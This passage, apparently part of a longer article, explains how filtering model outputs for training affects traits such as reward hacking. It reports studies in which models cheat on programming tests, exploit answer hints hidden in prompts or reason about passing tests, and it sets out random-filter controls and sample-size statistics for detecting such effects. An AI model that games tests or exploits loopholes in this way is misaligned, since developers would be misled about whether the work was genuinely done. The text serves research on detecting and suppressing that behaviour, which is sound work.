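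This probably happened because the answers included the model's reasoning. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one of the tests was wrong. Such reasoning is a response to an instruction when the leading prompt is present, but without the prompt the model learns to think about passing the tests unprompted, and sometimes acts on this. The filter scored only the final program, so it left the linked trait, attention to the tests, in the training data.

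Hidden transfer of the kind found with number sequences could also have contributed, so the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more after training without the leading prompt, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before, cheated less after the same training. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it. Because the effect carried over to other models, the visible reasoning probably accounts for at least part of it. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test this more directly, but the researchers did not do so.

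They found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Still, a 2026 result fits the same explanation. Khalifa and colleagues did the reverse. They told a model to exploit the loophole during training, then removed that instruction for the test. The model hardly cheated in the test, but the method also made it solve fewer problems honestly early in training.

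The honest examples in *Countdown-Code* did not have this side effect. There, o4-mini had cheated without being told to, and Khalifa and colleagues used the same prompt to generate the examples and to train on them. A developer who wants to filter out cheating should therefore use the same prompt at both stages, and measure S in the reasoning as well as in the final answers.

### Recovering a decline that other changes hide

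Suppose selection lowers the share of answers that choose a gamble by 4 percentage points in one round, while something else about the training raises it by 6. The share rises by 2 points, so the forecast appears to have failed. A random-filter run, which trains on outputs chosen at random, would show the 6-point rise alone. The selected run would end 4 points lower because of selection.

| Training data | Before | After | Change |
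|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge preferred | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| Answers kept at random | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Difference due to selection | | | −4 |

The selected and random runs should start from the same saved model and use the same number of answers, training steps and settings. The random run should also keep as many answers to each prompt as the selected run does. Otherwise the comparison mixes selection within prompts with selection across them. With a trait near 50 per cent, a random set of 1,000 answers typically differs from its pool by 1.6 percentage points by chance. That is large compared with an effect of 4 points, so the control is worth repeating with several random sets.

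The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be true near the end of the scale. If a model already gambles in 97 per cent of its answers, nothing can raise that share by 6 points, so the control will understate how strongly the rest of the training favours gambling.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts contained the answer in disguised form, and stopped before the model came to rely almost entirely on these hints. They then sampled new answers, kept the correct ones, and selected a training set from them either at random or with GRIFT, a filter meant to remove answers that depend on the hint. GRIFT calculates how training on each answer would change the model's parameters and groups answers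 with similar effects. A stronger model then inspects a few answers from each group to decide which group's answers depend on the hint.

Wang and colleagues report how often the model was right when it had the hint, and how often it was right whether the hint was correct or not. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of problems it solved only because of the hint.

| | Programming: right with the hint | Programming: right only because of it | Mathematics: right with the hint | Mathematics: right only because of it |
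|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.5% | 29.9% | 42.0% | 11.5% |
| Random selection | 54.6% | 38.7% | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| GRIFT | 32.8% | 9.5% | 45.7% | 8.6% |

In programming, reliance on the hint rose by 8.8 points with random selection and fell by 20.4 with GRIFT, so the filter's own effect was −29.2 points. In mathematics, its effect was −5.2 points, but comparing GRIFT only with the starting model would give −2.9. Accuracy with the hint is a misleading measure of the trait here. In mathematics, it was nearly the same with GRIFT as with random selection because the filtered model solved more problems honestly and fewer by using the hint.

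The control also shows when a filter makes cheating worse. When the outputs were filtered with TRACE, an older method of detecting cheating, the share of programming problems that the model solved only because of the hint rose to 51.8 per cent, 13 points higher than with random selection. These results come from one small model, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues' random selection is a control for the second filter only, because both training sets had already passed a first filter for correct answers. A hint makes an answer more likely to be correct, so some of the 8.8-point rise may be a response to the first filter. To measure the effect of both filters together, the control would have to be a random sample of everything the model wrote.

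### How many answers does it take to detect a small decline?

A developer may also miss a real decline because the test is too small. If the trait is a share p, measured with n independent answers from each of two models, the standard error of the difference between them is about

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

When two models' shares are both near 0.5 and each is measured from n answers, the standard error of the difference between them is about √(0.5/n). A fall of 0.01 is twice the standard error when n = 20,000. Even then, the measured fall would be less than two standard errors about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall requires about 40,000 answers from each model. The number of answers required is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so a fall of 0.10 reaches two standard errors with only 200 answers from each.

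Comparing a selected run with a random-filter run requires no more answers than comparing a model before and after training. Both runs start from the same model, so its starting value cancels and only the two final models need to be measured.

Answers to the same prompt are seldom independent. Vo and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 20 prompts from each student, and the mentions of owls in the tenth generation came from only six to nine of the prompts. One student mentioned owls in 20 per cent of its answers. Allowing for the dependence between answers made the error range for that figure about 1.4 times as wide, so the student's 60 answers gave about as much information as 30 independent ones. Adding new prompts usually narrows the error range more than sampling further answers to the old ones.

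Estimating what a training procedure usually does requires repeated training runs, however precisely each model is measured. In *value dynamics*, some runs that differed only in random seed moved in opposite directions. If the final values of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a 1-point difference between selected and random training needs 32 runs of each kind to reach two standard errors, even with perfect measurement. For an expected decline this small, the cost of repeated training may matter more than the cost of testing.

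### Where the comparison with human intelligence holds

The masking example has the same structure as the claim that better conditions have hidden a genetic decline in human intelligence. For both models and people, mistakes about who belongs in the pool can also distort S, and the same test can measure different things in different generations.

The main difference between models and people is that developers can copy a model exactly, train the copies on different sets of kept outputs and repeat the whole procedure. Nobody can raise the same generation of people twice, once with selection and once without, and the Norwegian comparison of brothers is only a partial substitute. If a developer claims that selection is reducing a trait even though the trait is visibly rising, training a copy on outputs kept at random can confirm or refute the claim within a single round.

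People outside the company are in a position closer to the psychologists'. They can compare two released models, but the developer may have changed the data, the training method and the system prompt together. Developers may be unable to afford to repeat their largest training runs. They can run the controls on smaller models, but the larger model may respond differently.

A genetic decline hidden by a change in living conditions would become visible if those conditions returned to what they were, because genes and living conditions are separate causes. In a model, however, selection and the rest of training change the same parameters. Even if a random-filter run shows that selection made the model gamble 4 points less than it otherwise would have, the lower rate may not appear when the other influence stops.

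A system prompt is more like living conditions, because removing it leaves the parameters unchanged. Without their usual prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although the original teachers still did in 75 to 87 per cent of their answers. The researchers then measured how each student's internal activity differed from the original model's and added this difference to the original model's activity. The original model then began to mention owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, also without the prompt.
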